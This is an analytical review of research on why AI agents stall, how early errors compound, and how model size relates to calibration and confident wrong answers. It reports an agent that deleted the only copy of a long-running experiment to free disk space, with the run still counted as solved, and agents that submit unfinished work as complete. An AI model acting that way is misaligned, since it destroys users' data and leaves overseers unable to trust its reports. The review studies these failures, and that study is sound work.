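GLM-5.2 closed 53% of the gap between random and perfect choice on TBLite, compared with 28% and 31% for the small models. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B had succeeded once in 32 attempts. It rated 31 of them as successes, so its choice was no better than random, while GLM-5.2 picked the one correct run.

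The large model's advantage was smaller when the 32 runs came from GLM-5.2 itself. In that case, it closed 52% of the distance on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 44% and 47% for the small models. The models judged the runs only by reading them, so an agent that could run its own tests on the finished work might do much better, whatever its size.

An agent that cannot tell whether a step worked can get stuck, because it may repeat a step that already succeeded or build on one that failed.

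### Knowing when a task is too hard

The researchers also asked each model to estimate its chance of success before each task. They define overconfidence as the average estimate minus the actual success rate. Each estimate in this table is the model's reported overconfidence plus its success rate on TBLite.

| | Actual success | Average estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | About 86% | 13 points |
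| Tmax-9B | 55% | About 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | About 80% | 38 points |

The small models were much more overconfident, mainly because they succeeded less often. All three models expected to succeed on roughly 80% of tasks. A program that predicted 80% for every task would be overconfident by 7 points if it had GLM-5.2's success rate and by 38 points if it had Qwen3.5-9B's. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

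The small models' estimates of their chances of success did partly reflect difficulty. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the average estimate fell by about 22 points for Tmax-9B and 17 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 9 for GLM-5.2. Success rates fell slightly more than the estimates, so every model's overconfidence rose by two or three points. An agent that expects to succeed at a hopeless task has little reason to ask for help early, so it has more time to get stuck.

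### Thinking instead of acting

Some agents stall by reasoning about what would happen instead of trying it. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Danger of Overthinking*, using 3,908 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. They describe three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent writes longer and longer plans but hardly carries them out. In premature disengagement, it ends the task based on a predicted result that it hasn't checked. In rogue actions, it issues a chain of dependent commands at once, without waiting to see whether each one worked.

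Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored each run from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the repair had succeeded. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts, who checked 20 runs. Models trained for long reasoning averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2, and higher scores tended to accompany fewer repairs. The score also helped predict which runs of the same model would succeed. OpenAI's o1 at low reasoning effort fixed 21.0% of the faults with a single run and 27.3% with the lower-scoring of two runs.

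Cuadron and colleagues compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. In both families, smaller models overthought more. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to understand the responses from their tools and rely on their own reasoning instead, but they did not test this explanation. Accuracy may again account for part of the trend, since smaller models usually repair fewer faults and an agent has more reason to keep planning or to quit when a run is going badly.

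o1's overthinking score was slightly lower at high reasoning effort (2.4) than at low effort (2.8), so more reasoning did not in itself mean more overthinking. Changing the interface had a much larger effect. When o1 could call tools through a built-in function instead of writing commands as text, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Some of a model's apparent reluctance to act may therefore come from difficulty using a particular scaffold.

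The score also does not cover every kind of stall. The judge's instructions describe an agent that keeps retrying similar settings, but waits for a response each time, as an example of a 0, the best score. The same agent would do very badly on a count of repeated calls.

### Stuck because the rules are hidden

In the software tasks, the agent is told what to do and can look up much of the rest. Xu and colleagues built four environments that are closer to an unfamiliar situation because their rules are hidden. In one, the agent has to switch on a set of lights, but each light responds only when certain others are on or off. When a light doesn't respond, the agent gets a general failure message and has to work out why. In the other environments, the agent trades stocks, manages a power grid or installs compatible software packages.

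Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average success rate on the lights, 44%, compared with 82% for people. The researchers read 47 of its failed runs by hand and often found several problems in one run.

| Problem | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Poor exploration | 38 (81%) |
| Failure to use earlier evidence | 27 (57%) |
| Repeating invalid actions | 13 (28%) |
| Poor planning | 2 (4%) |

Poor exploration often meant settling on a rule too soon. Suppose light 3 works only if light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent that switches on light 2 and then light 3 may conclude that only light 2 matters. When light 3 later fails because light 1 is on, the agent won't be able to explain why. Repeating an invalid action is the most visible sign of being stuck, but here it was much less common than the mistaken beliefs that can lead to it.

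A longer memory did not always help. On the software packages, Gemini succeeded 66% of the time when it could see its last 200 turns, 77% with the last 100, and 71% with the last 50. Old failures may crowd out useful evidence in a long memory, while a memory that is too short loses that evidence.

Models with higher loop ratios succeeded less often. This does not show that looping caused the failures, because an agent that solves a task stops, while one that fails can keep repeating itself until the 200-step limit. Still, some weak models did no better than a program that chose actions at random and so did not keep retrying the same failed approach.

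Xu and colleagues did not classify the failures of smaller models, but they repeated the tests with the rules stated, as Ning and colleagues did with their games. The table gives some of the results for the lights.

| Model | Success with hidden rules | Success with stated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 12% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 15% | 90% |
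| GLM-4, 9 billion | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-4, 32 billion | 14% | 60% |

When the rules were hidden, the largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, did only slightly better than the middle one, with 4 billion, and both failed most of the time. When the rules were stated, the larger model did much better than the smaller one. The larger model had mostly failed to discover the rules, while the smaller one could hardly use them even when it knew them. Two agents that repeat the same useless action can therefore need different help, since a hint about the rules would help the larger model but do little for the smaller one.

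### Ending the search too soon

The best models of late 2026 can discover the rules of many new games, but they still stop looking too early in a less familiar setting. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) had them control a simulated robot in a kitchen. In each of the ten tasks, the agent has to find hidden information, such as which drawer contains an object or what is on the underside of a mug. It gets 200 decisions and has to press a submit button when it thinks it has finished. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 23.8% of the time.

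For three models, the researchers used fixed rules instead of an AI judge to find the earliest mistake that the agent had not repaired behind each unmet requirement.

| Earliest mistake | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence: the agent never looked | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Wrong decision: it had the evidence but misused or ignored it | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Failed action: it dropped or misplaced something, for example | 23% | 21% | 19% |
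| Side effect: it disturbed something else and did not fix it | 13% | 7% | 12% |

In about a quarter of all failures, the agents never opened the drawer, box or other hiding place that held the object they needed, even though that hiding place had typically appeared in their camera images at least five times. When the researchers hid objects that had previously been in view, the success rate fell by 8 to 10 points, and all the additional failures came from missing evidence.

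Although the three models made similar mistakes, they ended their attempts very differently.

| Model | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Stopped without submitting | Ran out of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.8% | 30.2% | 13.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.2% | 61.8% | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.8% | 31.6% | 53.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.2% | 62.8% | 3.4% | 21.6% |
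| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 53.6% | 34.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.0% | 55.6% | 0.8% | 41.6% |

How a run ended was more closely related to the model's developer than to its success rate. Both Claude models often stopped by themselves, both OpenAI models usually submitted unfinished work, and the two Google models ran out of decisions most often. How an agent gives up may therefore depend more on its training than on its size, though two models per company is a small sample.

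A wrong submission and a stop both count as failures in this test, so an agent never scores worse by submitting than by stopping. Outside the test, a robot that reports it could not finish is more useful than one that presents unfinished work as complete. A count of failures would not show that difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Strong agents can also get stuck in loops. One task requires the robot to open a box by sliding several bolts in the right order. Opus 5.5 succeeded 94% of the time when it could see the locking mechanism. When a cover hid the mechanism, the robot had to learn the order by trying the bolts, and Opus 5.5's success rate fell to 37%. In 12 of its 26 failed attempts, it pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 95% of the time either way, but it needed an average of 120 decisions with the cover on,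 compared with 85 without it.

Liu and colleagues also tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash, on 60 of the easier tasks, and neither solved any. When the researchers gave them the hidden information and tested single skills, such as opening a drawer, they succeeded 2% and 18% of the time, compared with 72% to 81% for the three stronger models. The open models seem to have failed in a different way from the stronger ones, mainly because they could not control the robot. But because they controlled it so poorly, the test reveals little about whether they would have searched long enough.

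### When stopping is the plan

Designers sometimes want a machine to stop when it meets something unfamiliar, but stopping can cause other problems. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several Waymo driverless taxis caused traffic jams in November 2026 because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo then temporarily paused its service. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that on November 23, with more storms on the way, Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco indefinitely, and the mayor thanked the company for the decision.

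A self-driving car that stops at the edge of deep water has probably avoided a worse mistake, but it can still block the street, including for drivers who know another way around. Keeping the cars off the road before a storm prevents these jams but leaves passengers without a ride. The harm done by stopping therefore depends on when and where it happens, which none of the stalling detectors measures.

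Whether stopping is the right choice also depends on how many machines stop at once. A driver who is unsure about a flooded street holds up one car, but every car in a fleet may run the same software and respond to the flood in the same way. A help desk could have this problem too. Passing the audit-log ticket to a person is the right choice when one customer asks for an export, but if a change in the law leads thousands of customers to ask on the same morning, every copy of the agent will pass its ticket to the same few people.

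## Do early mistakes spread further in larger models?

An agent's model reads the record of its earlier steps before it takes the next one, so an early error can affect the whole run. If the agent sends the audit-log ticket to the wrong team and carries on, it will tell the customer that this team has the request, and it will look in the wrong place when the customer asks for news. Larger models make fewer errors, but each error could still do more damage.

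### How errors compound

If errors are independent, so that each step is correct with probability p regardless of what happened before, the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right would then complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula around to find the length of task, H, that a model completes with probability s:

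H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

With s set to one half, the formula gives these lengths.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed without error half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% halves the errors and roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete with the same chance of success. A larger model can therefore be much more useful for long tasks even if it scores only slightly higher on tests of single steps.

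In real runs, agents are more likely to get a step wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, using human labels of correct and incorrect steps. In software repair, agents got 40.4% of steps wrong after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one, a ratio of about 14. In command-line tasks, which the researchers call computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%, a ratio of about 11.

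Such errors come in clusters. At the rates for software repair, an agent completes 30 steps without an error about 40% of the time, and about 4.8% of its steps are wrong in the long run. If errors were equally frequent but independent, only 23% of runs would have none. Clustering therefore increases the share of runs without errors but makes the remaining runs much worse.

These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. Suppose about 12% of all steps come from runs that are too hard for the agent, where it gets each step wrong 40.4% of the time, and it makes no errors in any other run. The error rates after wrong and correct steps would again be 40.4% and 3.0%, even though no error influenced another. An agent can also get five steps in a row wrong by following one bad plan. To show that errors spread, researchers have to change the earlier errors and keep everything else the same.

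### A task with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a list that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "drive" (12) and "alone" (−5), the total is 12 and then 7.

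The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. Every model except the smallest in each family was almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

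Larger models lasted noticeably more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge. Taking a majority vote among many answers from Gemma 3 12B helped only slightly, which suggests that many of its errors recurred across answers.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

To test whether errors spread, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They checked only whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, so a wrong total from an earlier turn did not count as a new error.

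Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, so a long record causes some errors by itself. This drop largely disappeared in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But when the researchers put more errors into the record, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

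The researchers state in one caption that size increases self-conditioning, but in the main text they claim only that size does not reduce it. The weaker claim is safer, because a larger model is more accurate when its earlier output contains no errors, so its accuracy can fall further.

Training models to reason before answering made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models trained this way were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation, or that the models may start afresh on each turn because the software deletes their earlier reasoning.

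Deleting old turns also helped ordinary models, which fits the second explanation. Deletion works here because the task requires only the latest total, but a help desk agent that lost its early turns would lose the customer's request. Telling models to recheck their previous answers worked less well. Gemma models improved at first but ran out of room for text sooner, and the Qwen reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

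Reasoning also mattered more than size when models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, added more than 100, and GPT-5 added 2,176.

It is harder to say how often self-conditioning causes ordinary agents to fail. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in a simulated household. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent can also repeat a mistake because it can't find a better approach.

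### Do larger models' answers deteriorate faster?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that mistakes snowball faster in larger models. Chakrabarti asked models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families for long factual answers, such as biographies, without prior reasoning. Claude divided each answer into separate claims and searched the web for evidence. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to estimate the share of unsupported claims at the start and end of an answer, and calculated

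deterioration = (share at end − share at start) ÷ share at start

The table gives the results for biographies written by Qwen3 models. The shares at the end and the largest possible deterioration can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Unsupported at end | Deterioration | Largest possible deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 98.6% | 1.6% | 3% |
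| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 95.3% | 5.8% | 11% |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 92.2% | 38.7% | 50% |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 69.2% | 63.2% | 136% |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 35.9% | 127.2% | 533% |
| 32 billion | 13.8% | 45.5% | 229.6% | 625% |

The largest model deteriorated the most in percentage points and by far the most in relative terms. But even at the end of an answer, its share of unsupported claims was less than half the smallest model's share at the start. The smallest model had almost no room to get worse, since going from 97% to 100% would be a deterioration of only 3%.

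Log-odds avoid this ceiling. In the six Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, the log-odds of an unsupported claim rose by 0.72, 0.82, 1.78, 1.12, 1.09 and 1.65 over a biography. The rise was smallest in the two smallest models, but it followed no steady trend from 4 billion parameters upward. On LongFact++, a broader set of questions, the rise was 0.40 for the smallest model and between 0.81 and 1.14 for the four largest. In the OLMo and Llama families, the largest model deteriorated faster than the smallest on LongFact++ but more slowly on biographies.

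The order of the facts could also explain part of the deterioration. If a biography starts with well-known facts and moves on to obscure ones, a model that knows only the well-known facts will make more errors as it writes, even if none of those errors leads to another. A tiny model that knows neither kind of fact will be wrong throughout.

Chakrabarti therefore looked at pairs of consecutive claims, this time on LongFact++. The odds ratio in the last column, calculated from the published rates, is the odds that a claim is unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported, divided by the odds when the previous claim was supported.

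| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio of the two rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 95% | 1.28 | 6.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 44% | 84% | 1.93 | 6.7 |
| 4 billion | 33% | 75% | 2.25 | 6.1 |
| 8 billion | 23% | 65% | 2.85 | 6.2 |

Chakrabarti relies on the ratio between the rate of unsupported claims after another unsupported claim and the rate after a supported one. This ratio more than doubles with size, but the odds ratio hardly changes. Counting supported claims instead makes the ratio fall with size. The smallest model was 5.2 times as likely to make a supported claim after another supported one as after an unsupported one (26% against 5%), while the largest was 2.2 times as likely (77% against 35%).

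To reduce the influence of difficult topics, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The smallest model was again the exception, with an odds ratio of 1.4, compared with 2.3 to 2.4 for the other three. The title's claim therefore depends largely on a relative measure that rises when a model starts with fewer errors.

### Bias, risk and a stronger model

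Chakrabarti explains the supposed snowballing by comparing each model with a stronger one, the "oracle", usually the largest model in the same family. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = ln P(x) in the model − ln P(x) in the oracle

Averaged over the tokens that the model might choose, this gives

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second part risk. Risk is high when the two models disagree much more about some tokens than about others. It differs from the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured, which compares repeated attempts at the same question. Risk made up 31% of the total for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 49% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Chakrabarti concludes that as models get larger, more of their error comes from how they choose among tokens and less from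 gaps in their knowledge.

However, risk's share tends to rise as two models agree more closely. Suppose the only possible tokens are A and B, and the oracle gives A a probability of 80%.

| Model's probability for A | Squared bias | Risk | Risk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.31 | 1.16 | 47% |
| 60% | 0.011 | 0.231 | 95% |
| 75% | 0.0001 | 0.016 | Over 99% |

When the models nearly agree, the average of δ is about half the average of δ². Squared bias is the square of that small average, so it is far smaller still, and almost all the remaining error is risk. The 14-billion-parameter model agrees with its 32-billion-parameter oracle more closely than the 1.7-billion-parameter model does, which could raise risk's share even if the kind of error stayed the same. Both squared bias and risk fell in absolute terms as models grew.

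An experiment gives better evidence that the choice of a token affects later claims. Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside each model. Where the two diverged, he made the model less likely to choose tokens with unusual levels of disagreement, while keeping the average disagreement the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models, and from 34.6% to 12.8% in Qwen3-8B. Increasing the risk did not bring a similar improvement in the Qwen and OLMo models.

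The true effect may be smaller, because Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model. The method also requires running a stronger model alongside the one being tested. The results show that an early choice can lead to later errors, but not that this happens more in larger models.

### Do longer tasks fail in different ways?

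If early errors spread, models should fail at long tasks for different reasons than at short ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues investigated this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). They built HORIZON, a benchmark with tasks on websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. They lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks, then collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

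Claude completed 96% of the shortest robot tasks, then 26%, 11% and 4% as the tasks got longer. If each increase in length had only added another task as easy as the first, and errors had been independent, the success rates would have been 93%, 89% and 86%. But longer tasks also create new ways to fail, so the steeper fall does not prove that errors spread. In one run, the robot reached for a second cube while its gripper still held the first, which could not happen in a task with one cube.

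Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their breakdowns sort failures by setting and model, not by task length, so they do not show this change. Planning errors ranged from 37% of failures in the operating system setting to 95% in the robot setting. The category for accumulated earlier errors made up only 0.1% of failures in the operating system setting and none elsewhere. That share is probably too low, because a bad early plan that ruined every later step could count as a planning error.

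The two models did differ in how they failed. On the operating system, 58% of GPT's failures were planning errors and 25% came from limited memory. Claude most often failed to deal with the state of the system (44%) or misunderstood instructions (23%). These differences are not evidence about size, since neither company publishes parameter counts. The paper is also inconsistent about which models it tested, because a chart with the same success rates names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

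### What feedback does, and whether size helps

In HORIZON's robot tasks, the model wrote its whole plan before the robot moved, so it could not correct a mistake along the way. Agents that get feedback as they work can do much better. Rahman and colleagues found that after their first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for command-line agents. Yet in their reasoning, the software agents missed the mistake in 76% of cases, while the command-line agents usually noticed it.

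The researchers attribute this contrast to feedback from the environment. In software repair, tests can reveal mistakes the agent overlooked and confirm that a repair worked. Without such tests, an agent may suspect that something is wrong but have no way to find out what would fix it.

This explanation is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues call the comparison directional because its samples are smaller. The two kinds of task also differ in ways other than feedback, and some of the software agents' mistakes may have been minor to begin with. Researchers could check the explanation directly by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without the test results.

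Feedback also helps only with the mistakes it checks for. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded, so the run counted as solved. In 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct, so even a person who checked the end of the run might have missed the failure.

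A model must find a mistake before it can undo it, and large models are poor at finding mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best results were 27% for software repair and 32% for command-line tasks. A model with 4 billion parameters did better after the researchers trained it on human labels, so this skill seems to depend more on training than on size.

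Rahman and colleagues do not compare recovery across agents of different sizes, but Chakrabarti's pairs of claims offer an indirect clue. After an unsupported claim, the next one was supported 5% of the time for the smallest model and 35% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The nearly constant odds ratio suggests that the larger model recovered more often because it was more accurate in general, not because it had a special ability to recover. Those models wrote from memory, without reasoning or feedback, so agents may behave differently.

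On the audit-log ticket, an agent of any size gets no new evidence that it chose wrongly unless the team sends the ticket back. A returned ticket would work much like a failing test.

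## Are larger models more often confidently wrong?

An agent that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could have passed the audit-log ticket to a person instead of naming a team. Larger models give fewer wrong answers on most tests, but they may or may not be better at identifying which of their answers are likely to be wrong. To find out, researchers need measures that separate confidence from accuracy.

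### Three measures of confidence

Suppose Models X, Y and Z answer the same 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each gets 45 of the easy questions and 15 of the hard ones right, so all three are 60% accurate. They differ only in the confidence they assign to their answers.

| | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
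| Model X | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model Y | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Model Z | 100% | 80% | 30 points | 0.28 | 0.81 |

To calculate calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps. Model Z is 10 points too confident on the easy half and 50 points too confident on the hard half, an average of 30 points.

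The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave a confidence of 50% would score 0.25. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Model X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. A company that wanted a person to check the doubtful answers could not use that confidence to choose them. Model Z is overconfident, but the company could correct for this by reading its "100%" as 90% and its "80%" as 30%, while no such correction would make Model X's confidence useful for choosing which answers to check.

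Accuracy affects these measures too. A model that always gives a confidence of 99% has a calibration error of 59 points if it is right 40% of the time, but only 9 points if it is right 90% of the time. A larger model can therefore look far better calibrated just because it answers more questions correctly. This is also why the small agents in *Blind Spots* looked so overconfident. A weak model can still get a good Brier score, because a model that nearly always fails and reports low confidence scores near zero, which is the best possible result. AUROC isn't tied to accuracy in this way, but it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty.

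### Larger models judged their own answers better

The classic study of size and confidence, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), compared four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models had the same basic design and amount of training text, and the main experiments used them before any post-training, so the comparison isolates size unusually well.

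On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each letter. Calibration improved with size in almost every case. Calibration did not noticeably correlate with accuracy across the tasks in one large collection, so the improvement probably did not come only from knowing more answers.

The result depended on the question format, however. When the researchers replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The audit-log ticket poses a similar problem, because the correct response is that no rule supports choosing any of the available teams.

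The models also judged their own answers by giving the probability that each was true. Larger models generally did this better. When the researchers kept only the answers that a model rated above 50%, accuracy rose, and more so for larger models. But models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a small model had written them than when a large model had. A larger model's mistakes may therefore be harder to spot, even for the model that made them.

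### Confidence on new kinds of task

Kadavath and colleagues then tested whether self-knowledge carries over to unfamiliar tasks. They sampled 30 answers per trivia question and trained the model to predict, before answering, how often it would be right. They tested this predictor on other kinds of task, including school mathematics problems, and compared it with a second predictor trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither predictor had trained on the school mathematics problems. The results are for the largest model.

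| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Model Z's problem occurred in real results on arithmetic. The predictor trained on trivia could distinguish the sums the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probability estimates were far off until it was also trained on arithmetic. On story completion, the predictor could hardly distinguish successes from failures and predicted failure for nearly every item.

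AUROC on the new tasks generally rose with model size, so larger models were better at recognizing their limits on unfamiliar tasks too. On most new tasks the models were underconfident, meaning their predictions were too low. On school mathematics, the predictions went from mostly too low to too high once the predictor had trained on more kinds of task. Because the direction of the error varied, a developer could not have corrected the predictions by subtracting a fixed amount.

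By contrast, models that Anthropic had post-trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated in a short side experiment. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly over the options, largely fixed this on three tests. Changing the temperature doesn't change how a model ranks the options, so post-training had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence and left much of the underlying information intact.

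### Fewer non-answers, more wrong answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about size. The researchers tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families, ranging from GPT-3's smallest version to GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They worded each question in 15 ways and classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

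Larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers. They also avoided answering much less often, but wrong answers made up much of the difference. GPT-4 almost never avoided answering. Models did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, so users could not count on them to decline the questions they were most likely to get wrong. Even at the lowest level of difficulty, no LLaMA model answered 60% of questions correctly.

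The paper summarizes the trend with a ratio:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + avoidant)

The ratio rose with training computation. Zhou and colleagues call the tendency "ultracrepidarian", an old word for someone who gives opinions on things they know nothing about.

Participants who judged the models' outputs often mistook wrong answers for right ones, except on easy additions and a wide range of anagrams, where checking an answer takes little knowledge.

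Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA 2 models came in both a raw and a post-trained version with the same number of parameters, which helps to separate the effect of size from that of training. The post-trained versions avoided answering much less often and made many more errors, so training can produce this change without any change in size. But among the raw models, larger ones also gave incorrect answers considerably more often than smaller ones.

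That second trend is weaker evidence of growing overconfidence than it seems, because "avoidant" includes any output that is not an answer. A small raw model often continues a question with irrelevant text, which Zhou and colleagues count as avoidance even though the model has not declined to answer. If a larger raw model writes "town: Springfield" where a smaller one writes gibberish, the count of wrong answers rises because the larger model follows the format. The researchers did find that, among their non-answers, post-trained models genuinely admitted ignorance more often, but not often enough to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

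Outside experts raised further objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner noted that few people use a language model for anagrams or long additions. Pablo Haya Coll noted that the models dated from 2023 and reported that o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI had just released, did significantly better on the paper's examples. Zhou and colleagues replied with dozens of examples of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B failing in the same ways as the earlier models, but hand-picked successes and failures cannot show how common either is.

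Later models show that the trend was not inevitable. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more often than the older o4-mini. Rabanser and colleagues also found that calibration generally improved with size in recent agents.

### Why guessing pays

Models may guess because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) attributes this explanation to Kalai and colleagues (2025).

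Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose a model has a chance p of being right, and a wrong answer costs k points. Then

expected score from answering = p − k(1 − p)

Declining scores zero, so answering pays whenever

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, k is 0 and even a guess with a 1% chance of success is worth making. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. A company that considers the harm from misrouting a ticket nine times as large as the benefit of routing one correctly would want its agent to act only above 90% confidence. Tuning a model on ordinary tests does little to train it to be that cautious.

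Human preferences can also make models more likely to be confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that post-training has usually penalized answers that hedge or look uncertain, and that some developers have explicitly tried to make models that never evade a question.

This incentive could be stronger for larger models. On an ordinary test, the average score from a guess equals its chance of being right, and a model with more partial knowledge has a better chance on questions it can't answer reliably. If a small model has a 2% chance of naming the year of an obscure event, guessing earns it 0.02 points on average. A large model that can narrow the year to the right decade has about a 10% chance, so guessing earns it about 0.1 points. None of the experiments here tests whether reinforcement learning makes large models guess more for this reason.

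### A test with a penalty

Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, built AA-Omniscience to reward models for declining to answer when they lack the knowledge. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of a grade of coal coke to one decimal place. The models get no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

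A second AI model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

A model that declined every question would score 0. When the test came out in November 2025, that score would have ranked it fourth out of 36, because only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

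incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

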